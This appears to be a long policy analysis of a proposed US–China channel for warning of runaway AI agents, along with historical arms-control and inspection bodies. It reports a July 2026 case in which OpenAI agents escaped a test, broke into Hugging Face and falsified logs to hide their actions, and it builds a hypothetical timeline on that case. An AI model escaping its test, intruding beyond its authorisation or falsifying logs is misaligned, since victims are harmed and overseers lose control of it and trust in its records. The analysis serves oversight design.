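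The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement governed the conduct of American and Soviet warships, which had been shadowing each other so closely that they sometimes collided. It barred crews from simulating attacks by aiming weapons at passing ships, and required ships operating close together to signal what they were about to do. It put no limit on either fleet and needed no inspectors. Naval officers from both sides met every year to review incidents, and because they knew the work, they could often settle a complaint without involving diplomats.

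The American and Chinese armed forces have weaker versions of those meetings. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that a working group on maritime safety met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November and one on crisis communications met in Washington earlier that month. A memorandum on preventing military accidents was moving slowly, partly because American officials disagreed about it.

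For AI, the equivalent of the naval officers would be the engineers who test models and defend networks, but so far tariff negotiators have been in charge of the talks. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, this has an advantage because the trade teams meet often and have a stable relationship, but the AI talks are likely to lean towards trade-related issues such as export controls. A warning system that depends on progress in negotiations over chips could stop working during a trade dispute.

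The main contribution of the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which Washington and Moscow opened in 1988, was to staff a communication link day and night. Officers exchange written notices in fixed formats, so the recipient can tell from a format number whether a message concerns a missile launch or a moved bomber before anyone translates it. The two countries exchanged more than 25,000 notices under the New START treaty. In 2013 they agreed to use the same link for serious cyber incidents, and in October 2016 the Obama administration used it to warn Moscow about interference in the presidential election. The warning arrived, but Washington could not use the link to make Moscow admit anything.

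Less formal lines between Washington and Beijing have failed before the two sides even spoke. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon said that China's defence minister had declined a call from his American counterpart. A centre whose officers must acknowledge every message within an hour would make it harder to refuse contact, because silence would break an agreed rule.

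Unlike these arrangements, the 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident obliges governments to report accidents at home. The Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April of that year, and the Soviet government said nothing publicly until the evening of 28 April, after workers at a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. Under the convention, a country must immediately tell the IAEA and any state that could be affected what happened, when and exactly where. The duty applies if radioactive material crosses or may cross a border and could be of "radiological safety significance for another State". The convention sets no numerical threshold for that significance, so the country that had the accident decides whether the accident qualifies.

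The United States and China both belong to the convention, but its threshold works better for radiation than it would for AI. Other countries can detect fallout and use wind data to trace where it came from. An agent that breaks into a foreign computer may leave signs of a break-in without revealing its origin, especially if it has passed through rented machines in other countries. A government would therefore have a better chance of concealing a runaway agent than the Soviet Union had of concealing the Chernobyl accident in 1986.

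### The rules an AI channel would need

Experts who spoke to VOA suggested different events that could trigger a notice. Paul Triolo, of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, proposed sending one when an autonomous agent gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI-driven attack that shuts down a hospital.

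Chan's trigger would produce fewer notices, but they would often come too late to help. For example, an agent that steals passwords on Monday may do no visible damage until Thursday. Triolo's trigger would give earlier warnings, but many would be trivial. A compromise would require notice when an AI system that its developer no longer controls has entered, or may have entered, computers in the other country. It would exclude routine hacking by people who use AI as a tool. Chan's Brookings colleague Melanie Sisson argues that both leaders should hear quickly about any incident affecting nuclear command or similarly critical infrastructure.

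The trigger would also have to cover the dangers Bessent has raised. According to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, these include agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to groups outside government. A stolen model that could help build a biological weapon might not damage any computer, so it would need its own trigger.

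The reporting deadline should start when either side suspects an AI system, even if the first notice has to say that the cause is unknown. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models, shows why. OpenAI's technical report, published in August, dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. If OpenAI had been given 24 hours from that discovery to report, the warning would have come on 21 July, eight days after the attack ended.

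Triolo expects each government to need technical staff for the channel, either in its existing AI safety institute or in a new body. It is clear which government is responsible when an American company runs its own model on American chips. It is much less clear when someone downloads DeepSeek's weights and runs them in a Malaysian data centre, because DeepSeek cannot switch off that copy. The simplest rule would be that whichever government learns of the danger first sends the notice.

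**With what technical detail.** The recipient needs enough to find and block the agent, and a standard form could ask for:

- when the agent escaped and when it was last active
- the network addresses and accounts it has used
- whether it can copy itself or obtain more computing power
- whether anyone has stopped it, and how

The form should leave out the model's weights and the developer's training methods. Software flaws are harder to handle, because if the agent got in through a flaw that nobody has repaired, describing it would help the other side's hackers as well as its defenders. The sender could list the signs of a break-in immediately and describe the flaw after the software's maker has fixed it. Triolo told VOA that whether the channel lasted would depend on how well it protected sensitive information.

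**How the centres authenticate messages.** A false notice could, for example, persuade a bank to shut down healthy systems, so each centre must be able to confirm that a notice came from the other. China and the United States have different national encryption standards, and each may suspect a hidden weakness in the other's. They could sign every notice under both standards, or return to the 1963 solution of exchanging random keys through their embassies. A single memory card would hold enough keys for years of short text messages. The line should be separate from the networks that a runaway agent might reach, and the centres should send test messages daily.

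**How to tell a runaway agent from an attack.** A government that had ordered an attack could claim afterwards that an agent had escaped, and no message can prove otherwise. What the sender does next gives better evidence. Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 20% chance that an intrusion from America is deliberate. Suppose also that after a real accident Washington would stop the agents within hours 90% of the time, but that it would give up a deliberate operation that quickly only 30% of the time. (All three numbers are invented.) If the agents stop within hours, the chance that the intrusion was deliberate falls to

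0.2 × 0.3 ÷ (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 8%.

If they do not stop, it rises to 64%. The notice is therefore most useful as a promise the recipient can check on its own network. The 8% remains because a patient attacker could still give up one group of agents and keep another hidden.

Logs offer some further evidence. VOA, citing Reuters, says that the OpenAI agents tried to hide their actions by falsifying logs. Developers would need to store agents' logs where the agents could not reach them, and could give their government a hash of each day's logs. As at a declared data centre, the hashes would expose later changes but not entries that were false from the start.

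### If the July target had been Chinese

The example below is hypothetical, and the times in it are invented. It assumes that the agents that broke into Hugging Face had instead broken into a similar Chinese company, and that both countries already had a working centre and the rules above. It also assumes that companies in both countries had four hours to report to their own government or answer its questions.

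| Hour | What happens | Message |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Agents from an American company's test reach the Chinese company's servers | None |
| 8 | Chinese engineers notice unfamiliar accounts and begin to close them | None |
| 12 | The company reports the break-in to the Chinese centre | Domestic report |
| 13 | The Chinese centre sends the addresses and times, says the cause is unknown and asks whether an American AI system is involved | Query to Washington |
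| 14 | The American centre acknowledges the query and sends the addresses to cloud companies and AI developers | Acknowledgement to Beijing, domestic request |
| 18 | A developer finds the addresses in its test records, disconnects the agents and saves the logs | Domestic report |
| 19 | The American centre says that a private company's test went wrong, states when the agents stopped and lists every account they used | First notice |
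| 21 | Chinese engineers confirm that most of the traffic has stopped but find one account still active | Reply to Washington |
| 23 | The developer finds and stops a second group of agents | Second notice |
| 72 | The American centre sends a fuller account, with logs that match the stored hashes | Final report |

The reply at hour 21 may be the most valuable message in the sequence. The developer believed it had stopped everything, and only the victim could see that it had not. If the channel had carried warnings in only one direction, the second group might have kept working for days.

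Beijing gets its explanation 19 hours after the agents break in. Companies take 16 of those hours to notice the intrusion, report it and search their records, and the two centres take the other three. A faster line between the capitals would therefore save little time.

If no American rule required developers to search their records, the Chinese query would still arrive at hour 13, but Washington could not explain the intrusion until the ninth day if the developer took as long as OpenAI really did. Until then, Beijing would see hundreds of coordinated intruders on American computers, falsified logs, and an American government that claimed to know nothing. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that an American intelligence agency was responsible and recommend retaliation, two months before Xi was due in Washington.

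Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told the UN Security Council that in the real incident his team first tried to defend itself with closed American models, but their safeguards blocked the requests. According to Roytburg, the team then used an open model from China. The Chinese company would probably have started with such a model, so its position would have been easier in this respect.

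### Why reporting duties at home come first

A government cannot pass on a warning it has not received. Triolo argues that both countries would first need to require major AI companies to report serious incidents, and only then could they agree on a threshold for telling each other about them.

American rules are far from requiring a report within four hours, as in the example. No general federal law requires AI developers to report such incidents. California's 2025 law on frontier AI gives them 15 days to report most critical safety incidents, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law counts loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, so a break-in that exposed only data might not count.

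China requires victims to report sooner. Under rules in force since November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure have one hour to report a serious cyber incident, and most other network operators have four. But these rules concern incidents on an operator's own network, so a Chinese laboratory whose agent had broken into an American hospital might have no clear duty to tell anyone.

Companies also have reasons to delay reporting. A report can lead to lawsuits, lost customers and new restrictions, and under this arrangement the details might reach a rival government within hours. Legislators could reduce these risks by promising not to use a prompt report as evidence against the company and by letting the national centre decide what goes abroad. A company that feared punishment mainly for staying silent would be more likely to report an incident while its engineers were still unsure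 what had happened.

Another advantage of domestic duties, when the two countries trust each other so little, is that each can adopt them without waiting for the other. A rule that made American developers search their records quickly would still benefit an American hospital if the channel never opened.

### Modest exchange or empty talk?

The Brookings scholars expect little from the talks but think that even a little would be useful. Some of the experts VOA interviewed think a first meeting could succeed if the two sides exchanged information about recent incidents, safety practices and their views of the risks. Sisson said that even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later cooperation. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University called the conversation about risk "the low-hanging fruit". Bessent expects an exchange of test methods, which would be a step towards joint testing.

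The case for a channel without inspections is stronger for incidents than for AI risk in general. If an American engineer describes how agents escaped from a test, a Chinese engineer can check for the same problem in his own laboratory that week. Two officials who tell each other that AI must stay under human control learn almost nothing, because Xi and Bessent already say so in public.

The objection is that none of this changes how fast either country builds more powerful systems. In the two-player game described earlier, a warning channel does not change the payoffs from racing. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, doubts that the relationship can support much more than the September summit produced. He argues that cooperation is harder because China is close enough to the United States to believe it can catch up. He still thinks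 dialogue could help both governments understand the risks.

The events of November support the sceptics. Washington filed its rule on remote access to chips three days before the presidents met in Shenzhen. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* describes a warm meeting with promises of more cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough. Politicians can also use talks as an excuse to do nothing else, by pointing to the channel whenever someone asks for limits.

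Roytburg reports that Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, proposed three steps to the Security Council in September: small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then ways to verify commitments, and then a global alert system. Washington and Beijing have started with the alerts, which seems the better order for these two governments because verification could take years and AI agents have already broken out of their tests.

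After the 1972 naval agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, dangerous encounters at sea became less common, but both countries went on building warships. An AI channel that worked as well could prevent an accident from turning into a crisis, though companies would go on training larger models. For now, the two governments could name their duty offices, agree on a one-page form and exchange a test message without a treaty or inspectors.

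## What bodies have rival states set up to run their agreements?

An agreement with inspections needs someone to send the inspectors, pay them and interpret their findings. The United States and the Soviet Union did all of this themselves and argued about the results in a private commission. Argentina and Brazil founded a joint agency that sends each country's experts to inspect the other. Most governments with nuclear material or chemical plants admit inspectors from a large international organisation.

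### A commission without inspectors

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union limited their defences against ballistic missiles and froze their numbers of missile launchers. Neither let in inspectors. Each monitored the other with satellites and other national technical means, and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide things from them.

The Standing Consultative Commission handled questions that satellite monitoring could not answer. Each government appointed a commissioner and a deputy, paid for its own staff, and met the other side in Geneva at least twice a year. The proceedings stayed secret unless both commissioners agreed to publish them. No one on the commission had the authority to settle a dispute, so if the two sides disagreed, each reported to its own government, which decided what to do.

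In 1973, for example, American intelligence found a new type of silo under construction in Soviet missile fields, which would have violated the freeze if the silos were for missiles. Soviet officials told the commission that they were underground posts for launch crews, and the Americans accepted this after gathering more intelligence. The Soviet side complained that the large shelters American crews put over their own silos during construction blocked the view from above. The United States cut the size of the shelters by about half.

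Both cases concerned large objects that satellites had already detected. A similar commission for AI could ask why a small building in Inner Mongolia had twelve cooling towers, but it could do little about a training run that looked like ordinary work from outside.

### How New START worked

The New START treaty of 2010 limited each side to 700 deployed missiles and bombers and 1,550 deployed warheads. Satellites can count missile silos but not the warheads on each missile, so the treaty needed on-site inspectors.

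Every six months each side gave the other a list of its missiles, launchers and heavy bombers, with their locations and an identification number for each missile and bomber. Between lists, each side notified the other of any changes. Each side could make 18 inspections a year to check the lists, up to ten at bases with deployed weapons and up to eight at sites that held only non-deployed ones.

At a missile base, the hosts told the inspectors how many warheads each missile carried. The inspectors chose one missile, and the hosts opened it with the warheads covered so that the inspectors could count them without seeing their design. If the hosts said a covered object was not a warhead, the inspectors could check it with a radiation detector.

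If one in five of a country's missiles carried more warheads than it had declared, one random inspection would have a 20% chance of exposing this, and ten would have an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰). The two sides carried out 328 inspections before the pandemic stopped them in March 2020, and each used almost its whole quota.

A Bilateral Consultative Commission met in private, normally twice a year. It could adjust technical procedures by agreement but, like its predecessor, could not rule on disputes. The treaty, which expired in February 2026, created no joint staff or budget, and the inspectors worked for their own governments.

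Lists with serial numbers and random checks would suit AI chips well, but equal inspection quotas would not, because they were designed for two forces of similar size. If every data centre held 100,000 H100-equivalents, the United States would have about 140 data centres and China about 20. With eighteen inspections a year each, the United States could visit almost every Chinese site, but China could visit only one American site in eight. Beijing would want a quota in proportion to compute, which would require Washington to accept seven times as many inspections as it carried out.

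### Two different nuclear programmes in South America

The Brazilian–Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC) is the closest precedent for two national programmes with different technology. Argentina ran its power reactors on natural uranium and heavy water, and built a gaseous diffusion plant to enrich uranium. Brazil bought an American reactor that needed enriched fuel, and its navy developed centrifuges to enrich uranium. The Brazilian army and air force ran their own secret projects on a graphite reactor and laser enrichment.

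Both countries had military governments for much of this time, and both rejected the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) because it let five states keep their bombs. In 1981 a secret Brazilian study warned that Argentina could make a nuclear device sooner than Brazil. A 1984 Brazilian document listed explosives among the secret programme's aims, supposedly for peaceful uses such as digging canals. Nobody has found good evidence that either country started to build a weapon.

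The two governments spent 11 years getting used to each other before they founded the agency:

- In May 1980, still under military rule, they agreed to cooperate on peaceful nuclear energy.
- In November 1983 Argentina informed Brazil that it had learned to enrich uranium. Brazil returned the courtesy in 1987.
- In November 1985 two civilian presidents, Raúl Alfonsín of Argentina and José Sarney of Brazil, set up a joint working group, which met seven times in three years.
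- In April 1988 Alfonsín visited the Brazilian navy's enrichment centre.
- In November 1990 the two countries announced a common accounting system and, according to Nuclear Engineering International, began to inspect each other.

Argentina and Brazil signed the treaty that created ABACC in July 1991. Both congresses approved it within five months, which Marzo (2025), the agency's secretary, takes as a sign of strong political support. Neither country would have lost much by taking the earlier steps if the other had gone no further. A president who tours a centrifuge plant learns that it exists and that his hosts are willing to show it, but not how to build one.

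### Who inspects whom

ABACC is a small body, with a governing commission of four and a secretariat of 12 officers and 11 support staff, according to its *Annual Report 2024* (2025). Each country supplies half the commissioners and half the officers. The secretary and deputy secretary, one from each country, swap jobs every year.

The inspectors are part-time. At the end of 2024 the agency had 53 Brazilians and 47 Argentines on its list, most of whom work in their own country's nuclear sector. It calls them up for missions and sends them to inspect the other country's plants. They know the work, and they have an interest in finding out whether the neighbour is making a bomb. The drawback is that people who work for a plant's rival can see its secrets.

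| 2024 | Argentina | Brazil |
|---|---|---|
| Facilities | 50 | 25 |
| Inspections | 52 | 60 |
| Unannounced inspections (included above) | 2 | 15 |
| Visits to check a plant's design | 39 | 22 |
| Inspector-days | 156 | 387 |

For 2025, ABACC reports 119 inspections and 98 inspectors. The same rules apply to Brazil and Argentina, but Brazil took up 71% of the inspectors' time with a third of the facilities. This was partly because the operators of the Angra 2 power station were moving spent fuel into dry storage from April to September, and inspectors had to be there almost continuously.

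Under the common accounting system, plant operators record all their nuclear material. ABACC collects national reports based on these records and keeps one central set of accounts, which inspectors compare with what is in the plants. In 2024 they audited the books 95 times, took 1,581 measurements with portable instruments and sent 49 samples to laboratories. Between visits, 1,265 seals and 47 of the agency's own cameras showed whether anyone had moved anything.

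ABACC can use the same accounts for Brazil and Argentina because a kilogram of uranium-235 is the same whether it came from a centrifuge or a diffusion plant. It counts both countries' material in "significant quantities", each roughly the amount a bomb might require, and together they had 4,655. AI has no such unit, and the factors for converting between different systems change with the task and the software.

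### Why the neighbours brought in the IAEA

Outsiders may not trust the findings of an agency that belongs to the two countries it inspects. In December 1991 Argentina, Brazil and their joint agency, ABACC, signed an agreement with the IAEA that took effect in March 1994. The *1991 Agreement Between the Republic of Argentina, the Federative Republic of Brazil* (Centre for International Law, 1991) requires the IAEA to make its own measurements, take ABACC's work into account and avoid duplicating it. The two agencies take their samples together, from the same randomly chosen items. A committee of all four parties meets at least once a year and last met on 3 November 2026.

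The agreement also protects secrets. The IAEA may request only the minimum information it needs and may not pass it to other governments, except that it may give specific information to its governing board. If a state considers a plant's design especially sensitive, IAEA staff must read the documents on the premises of that state or of ABACC and leave them there. The states can refuse a particular IAEA inspector, although the board may step in if repeated refusals obstruct the agency's work.

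ABACC's secretariat is the first to judge whether each country has complied, and in 2024 it concluded that both had. If it found that one had not, the two Argentines and two Brazilians on the commission might well split evenly. The IAEA reaches its own conclusion and, according to NTI, an American research group, would refer a violation to the UN Security Council. The two governments fund ABACC in equal shares, but its annual report doesn't give the budget.

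### The covered centrifuges

In 2004 Brazil refused to let IAEA inspectors look at the centrifuges in its new enrichment plant at Resende, and put panels around the machines. It said it was protecting a commercial secret. Under a compromise, the centrifuges stayed covered but inspectors got a better view of the pipes running to and from them.

Inspectors can accept this because enrichment does not destroy uranium. About 0.711% of natural uranium is uranium-235. If a plant takes in 1,000 kilograms of natural uranium and produces enriched uranium containing 4% uranium-235 and leftovers containing 0.3%, about 111 kilograms of product and 889 kilograms of leftovers must come out. If the inspectors find only 101 kilograms of product, they can tell that about ten are missing without seeing the centrifuges.

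An operator could still run undeclared uranium through the plant at night and remove everything afterwards. To deter this, inspectors use cameras, surprise visits and wipes that pick up microscopic particles of uranium. In December 2025, ABACC (2025) trained six of its own inspectors and six from the IAEA to use these wipes in Brazil's plants.

A covered AI chip is harder to check because a computation doesn't produce a fixed amount of anything, so inspectors would need to check logs and re-run computations as well as read meters.

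### What made it easier

Argentina returned to civilian rule in 1983 and Brazil in 1985, and the new governments had little interest in the generals' nuclear ambitions. In 1990 President Fernando Collor of Brazil publicly closed a shaft that the military had apparently dug for a nuclear test. Neither country bordered a nuclear-armed enemy, so neither had to keep pace with a third state as India did with China. They were also negotiating a common market.

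Isolation was also becoming more damaging. The United States, suspicious of Brazil's programme, had blocked sales of fast computers to Brazil's state oil company and universities, and an agreement offered a way to end that isolation. The parallel with today's chips is limited, because China would be negotiating with the government that restricts its supply, while Brazil was negotiating with a different country.

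Judging by the dates, most of the trust between Argentina and Brazil seems to have come before mutual inspection, although the agency has helped to preserve it. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, inspection was safe because neither country was looking for targets to bomb. The United States and China are planning for a possible war over Taiwan, and they have not had a similar 11 years of building trust.

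ABACC also has few means of finding undeclared plants, though it checks declared material well. This gap would matter more for AI. The IAEA addresses the problem with a stronger agreement called the Additional Protocol, but both countries resisted it, partly because Brazil wanted to protect its nuclear submarine project. According to Cyber Policy Portal's *Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC)*, the group of countries that controls nuclear exports has treated the four-party agreement as equivalent to the protocol since 2011. That political decision gave inspectors no new way to find a hidden site.

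### The IAEA and its Board

International inspectorates are a popular model for AI governance. For example, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) draws on both the IAEA and its counterpart for chemical weapons, the OPCW.

The IAEA began as a more modest alternative to the Baruch Plan, a 1946 US proposal for an international body that would have controlled the world's uranium and run all dangerous nuclear work itself. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One of them concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because Soviet leaders saw it as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. China could object to a freeze on compute for the same reason.

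The IAEA, founded in 1957, leaves nuclear plants under national control and checks their records of nuclear material, much as ABACC does. Every NPT member without nuclear weapons must declare its nuclear material and accept these safeguards. After inspectors found in 1991 that Iraq had hidden a weapons programme alongside its declared plants, the Additional Protocol gave the agency more information and access to more places.

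The results depend heavily on that extra access. DevelopmentAid's *IAEA confirms safeguards in place for 190 States in 2024* reports that the agency could confirm that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in only 75 states. For most of the others, it could confirm this only for declared material. Inspectors of AI chips would likewise need to check whether a state had declared all its chips, as well as whether its declaration was accurate.

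The International Atomic Energy Agency makes around 3,000 inspections and other verification visits a year, on a safeguards budget of more than €150 million. Its member states fund it, and richer states pay more. The inspectors report to the director general, and a Board of 35 governments decides by vote whether a state has broken its agreement. The Board can refer the case to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions.

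That last step would fail for the two AI powers, since each has a veto in the Security Council. Neither has experience of full IAEA safeguards either, because recognised nuclear weapon states choose which civilian plants to offer for inspection and exclude their weapons programmes. The IAEA's inspections have served to check that other countries do not acquire nuclear weapons.

The comparison between nuclear technology and AI works better for the physical goods involved. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide make each specialised nuclear good under export control, while only one to three companies carry out many of the steps in making AI chips.

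### The OPCW and the inspection nobody has requested

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, enforces a ban that took effect in 1997. It has about 500 staff and a budget of about €80 million a year. Its members pay most of that, on a scale like the UN's. Its inspectors watched the destruction of some 72,000 tonnes of declared chemical weapons, the last of it in the United States in 2023. They worked for years inside American and Russian military sites, so great powers can tolerate international inspectors there, although those sites existed to destroy weapons that the two countries no longer wanted.

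The OPCW also inspects ordinary chemical plants, which routinely handle chemicals that can be used in weapons. One ingredient of mustard gas, for example, is also used in ballpoint pen ink. Before the pandemic, OPCW inspectors made about 240 industrial visits a year. Chemical companies helped design these visits during the negotiations and tested them in their own plants.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member that suspects another of cheating can demand a challenge inspection of any place on the other's territory, declared or not, and the accused state cannot refuse. The 41 governments on the council of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of them vote within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or outside the convention. The accused state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors land,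 and may then negotiate over how much of the site they see.

This negotiation, known as managed access, lets the hosts remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off their computers, and limit inspectors to a random selection of rooms. At a chemical plant, the secrets these measures hide are mostly irrelevant to the inspection, but inspectors visit an AI data centre to examine the computers themselves.

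No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has requested a challenge inspection. A government that made an accusation would have to reveal some of what its spies knew, would look foolish if the inspectors found nothing, and might face a challenge in return. Governments have preferred to ask questions privately and, in Syria, to use fact-finding missions that the accused state agreed to receive. American law lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, although the convention has no such exception.

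The effect of the right to call a challenge inspection is hard to judge because nobody uses it. It may have deterred some violations, since a government planning a secret plant had to consider that inspectors could arrive within days, or it may have become an empty threat. A US–China agreement that relied on challenge inspections to deal with undeclared sites would depend on one government being willing to call one publicly when relations were strained.

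### Why biological weapons have no inspectorate

The 1972 convention that bans biological weapons contains no verification system. Governments negotiated one from 1995 to 2001, and the draft protocol ran to about 200 pages. Under the draft, states would have declared their most relevant laboratories and factories. A new organisation would have made short visits to randomly chosen sites among them and investigated suspected violations.

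In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft. Its chief negotiator, Donald Mahley, argued that the inspections would not catch a determined violator and would put military and commercial secrets at risk. The two objections are consistent. As Coe and Vaynman's theory predicts, the United States was unwilling to give other countries as much access as it would have needed from them to be satisfied that they were complying.

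The first objection is serious in biology because the same fermenter can grow a vaccine strain or a weapon, and a competent crew can clean it before inspectors arrive. Bacteria also cannot be accounted for in the way plutonium is. A culture that doubles every half hour grows a million-fold in ten hours, so inspectors learn little from checking whether every vial is present.

The second objection came largely from drug companies. A new strain or production method could be very valuable, and a visitor might learn it from a label or a swab. The American government was also protecting its defensive research, some of which came close to what the treaty prohibited. In September 2001 the *New York Times* reported that American agencies had secretly built a model of a Soviet germ bomb to study it.

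Supporters of the protocol, including most of Washington's European allies, replied that it did not have to catch every violator, because one who expected visitors would have to spend money and effort on a cover story and might make a mistake. The talks worked by consensus, so the supporters could not go ahead without the United States. Export controls on biological equipment were another obstacle, because China, Iran and several other states wanted the protocol to loosen them and Western governments refused.

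AI shares most of these problems: equipment that also has innocent uses, companies whose value lies in their methods, and a dispute over export controls in the same negotiations. Model weights are also easy to copy, just as bacteria are easy to grow. Large training runs are the exception because inspectors can count the chips, so an inspectorate for those runs could resemble the IAEA. An inspectorate for small experiments with new algorithms would face the same difficulties as the biological protocol, and probably the same opponents.

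AI companies might support international inspections, as the chemical industry did, rather than oppose them, as the drug industry did. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed their employees' call for tools to slow development, but neither has yet had to admit foreign inspectors.

### The conditions behind each model

The United States and China are closer to meeting the conditions for a bilateral commission than for a joint agency or an international inspectorate. A commission needs no outside judge and little trust, and they could start one with data exchanges alone. They would have to bargain hard over reciprocity, though, because their stocks of chips are unequal. A joint agency would give them better accounts and staff who know both countries' facilities, but they lack nearly all the conditions that made one easy for Argentina and Brazil to run. An international inspectorate could reassure other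 countries and reach data centres in Malaysia that a bilateral body could not, but it would have no power to punish either the United States or China.

| | Bilateral commissions | ABACC | IAEA | OPCW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who inspects | Nobody in 1972; each side's own officials under New START | Experts from each country, in the other | International staff | International staff |
| Who judges | The two governments | ABACC, with a separate judgement by the IAEA | Board of 35 governments | Council of 41 governments |
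| Who pays | Each side for itself | Both governments equally | Member states | Member states |
| What stays secret | Warhead designs | Centrifuges and sensitive plant designs | Plant designs and commercial data | Whatever managed access lets the host cover |
| Visits a year | Up to 18 by each side under New START | 112 inspections in 2024 | About 3,000 | About 240 to industry before the pandemic |
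| Conditions under which it worked | Similar forces; weapons that each side could count | Civilian governments, no regional arms race, one unit for all material | Members without nuclear weapons; material that balances | Weapons few armies wanted; support from industry |

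## Which institutions have been proposed for AI, and do they fit two programmes?

Proposals for AI institutions borrow from nuclear inspectors, aviation regulators and physics laboratories. To see how the designs differ, suppose a treaty prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ operations, and China has declared a cluster of 20,000 Ascend 950 chips. The operator reports a four-day training run, and the United States asks whether the run exceeded the limit.

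If an Ascend 950 has half an H100's peak speed on 16-bit numbers, the whole cluster peaks at about 10¹⁹ operations per second. The operator says the run achieved 25% of that speed, for a total of 8.6 × 10²³ operations, which the treaty allows. At 40%, the total would have been 1.4 × 10²⁴, which would have broken the treaty. Both governments agree on the number of chips and hours but disagree on the percentage, which depends on how good the operator's software is. The operator knows that much better than anyone in Washington.

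### A coalition with two vetoes

MIRI, which advocates a halt, published a draft agreement in November 2025 and a short summary in May 2026. MIRI expects a catastrophe if anyone builds superhuman AI with current methods, so its draft is the strictest of the designs.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a coalition that any country could join. An Executive Council would govern it, initially with two members, the United States and China, and could act only if both agreed. A permanent staff, the Coalition Technical Body, would track chips, check how they were used and police research. The Council would appoint the head of this staff for four years, and either Council member could veto the staff's decisions.

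In the test case, any run above 10²² operations would need prior written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, both already on site. The operator would have to show the technical staff its training code, its data and an estimate of the operations. The staff could calculate the total from the model's size and the amount of data, without arguing about chip speeds. Washington could then suspect only that the operator had departed from the approved plan, for example by training on more data. The staff could ask for saved copies of the model, and they would have to pass everything they learned to both governments.

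The formal complaint would move more slowly. China would have 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain, and a four-day run would be over by then. If the explanation did not satisfy Washington, the Council could find a violation only by consensus, which would require China's agreement. Challenge inspections of suspected sites would also need consensus, so the accused government could block them. It cannot do so under the chemical weapons convention, on which Scher and colleagues modelled these inspections. A veto would look suspicious, though, and the draft lets each country act on its own evidence if the Council fails.

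Requiring two approvals also gives each country a new way to put pressure on the other. American inspectors could refuse to approve Chinese runs during a trade dispute, and Chinese inspectors could retaliate. The draft allows appeals only to the Council, where each side has a veto.

The draft does account for separate stacks. It names Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 among the clusters it would cover. To handle different number formats, it counts either the operations performed or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so training in 8-bit numbers does not lower a developer's count.

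### Checks that leave the politics open

Harack and colleagues ask which agreements governments could verify, and do not propose a halt. They make deliberately pessimistic assumptions, such as that developers will learn to spread training over small sites with little loss and that armed forces will use AI for secret work. The report has 27 authors, including a MIRI researcher, and not all of them agree with every claim in it.

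| Example of an agreement | Verifiable today? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the sender tolerates possible misuse | The same |
| Pool resources for an international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect AI emergencies on computers and respond | No | Maybe |
| Regulate what data centres compute | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

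The dispute over the Chinese cluster belongs in the fourth row, so by their assessment nobody could settle it reliably today. They propose settling it later with simple recording devices at the cluster and a separate data centre that both sides have checked. Repeating samples of the disputed run there on Ascend chips and timing them could show whether the operator's 25% figure was plausible, without giving American inspectors the code or the weights.

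This would protect China's secrets better than MIRI's inspectors would, but it would mean waiting several years. It would also leave open the political questions of whether the two governments or an international staff would run the equipment, and who would declare a reading of 40% a violation.

### An IAEA for AI

In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI suggested that superintelligence would eventually need something like the IAEA. The usual proposal is a body open to all countries, with its own inspectors and a board of governments that votes on violations.

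Applying this to the Chinese cluster would give Washington a judge other than China. International inspectors would examine the logs, and a majority of the board could find against Beijing. But China could veto any penalty in the UN Security Council. The agency would also have trouble staffing the inspection, because most people who know how fast an Ascend cluster should run work in China, many of them for Huawei or its customers.

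Great-power interests are another weak point. Trager, Harack and colleagues point out in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023) that the IAEA was easier to govern because the permanent members of the Security Council all wanted to keep nuclear weapons away from everyone else. Their interests in AI diverge, and some would see a monitoring agency as a way to look inside a rival's best companies. Some states probably used the IAEA to acquire nuclear technology.

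Critics also say that the comparison is misleading because software, unlike plutonium, is easy to copy. A model with 500 billion weights, stored as 16-bit numbers, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a drive the size of a matchbox, and anyone who has the file can copy it in minutes. If an agency counted models as the IAEA counts uranium, its count would be out of date within a day.

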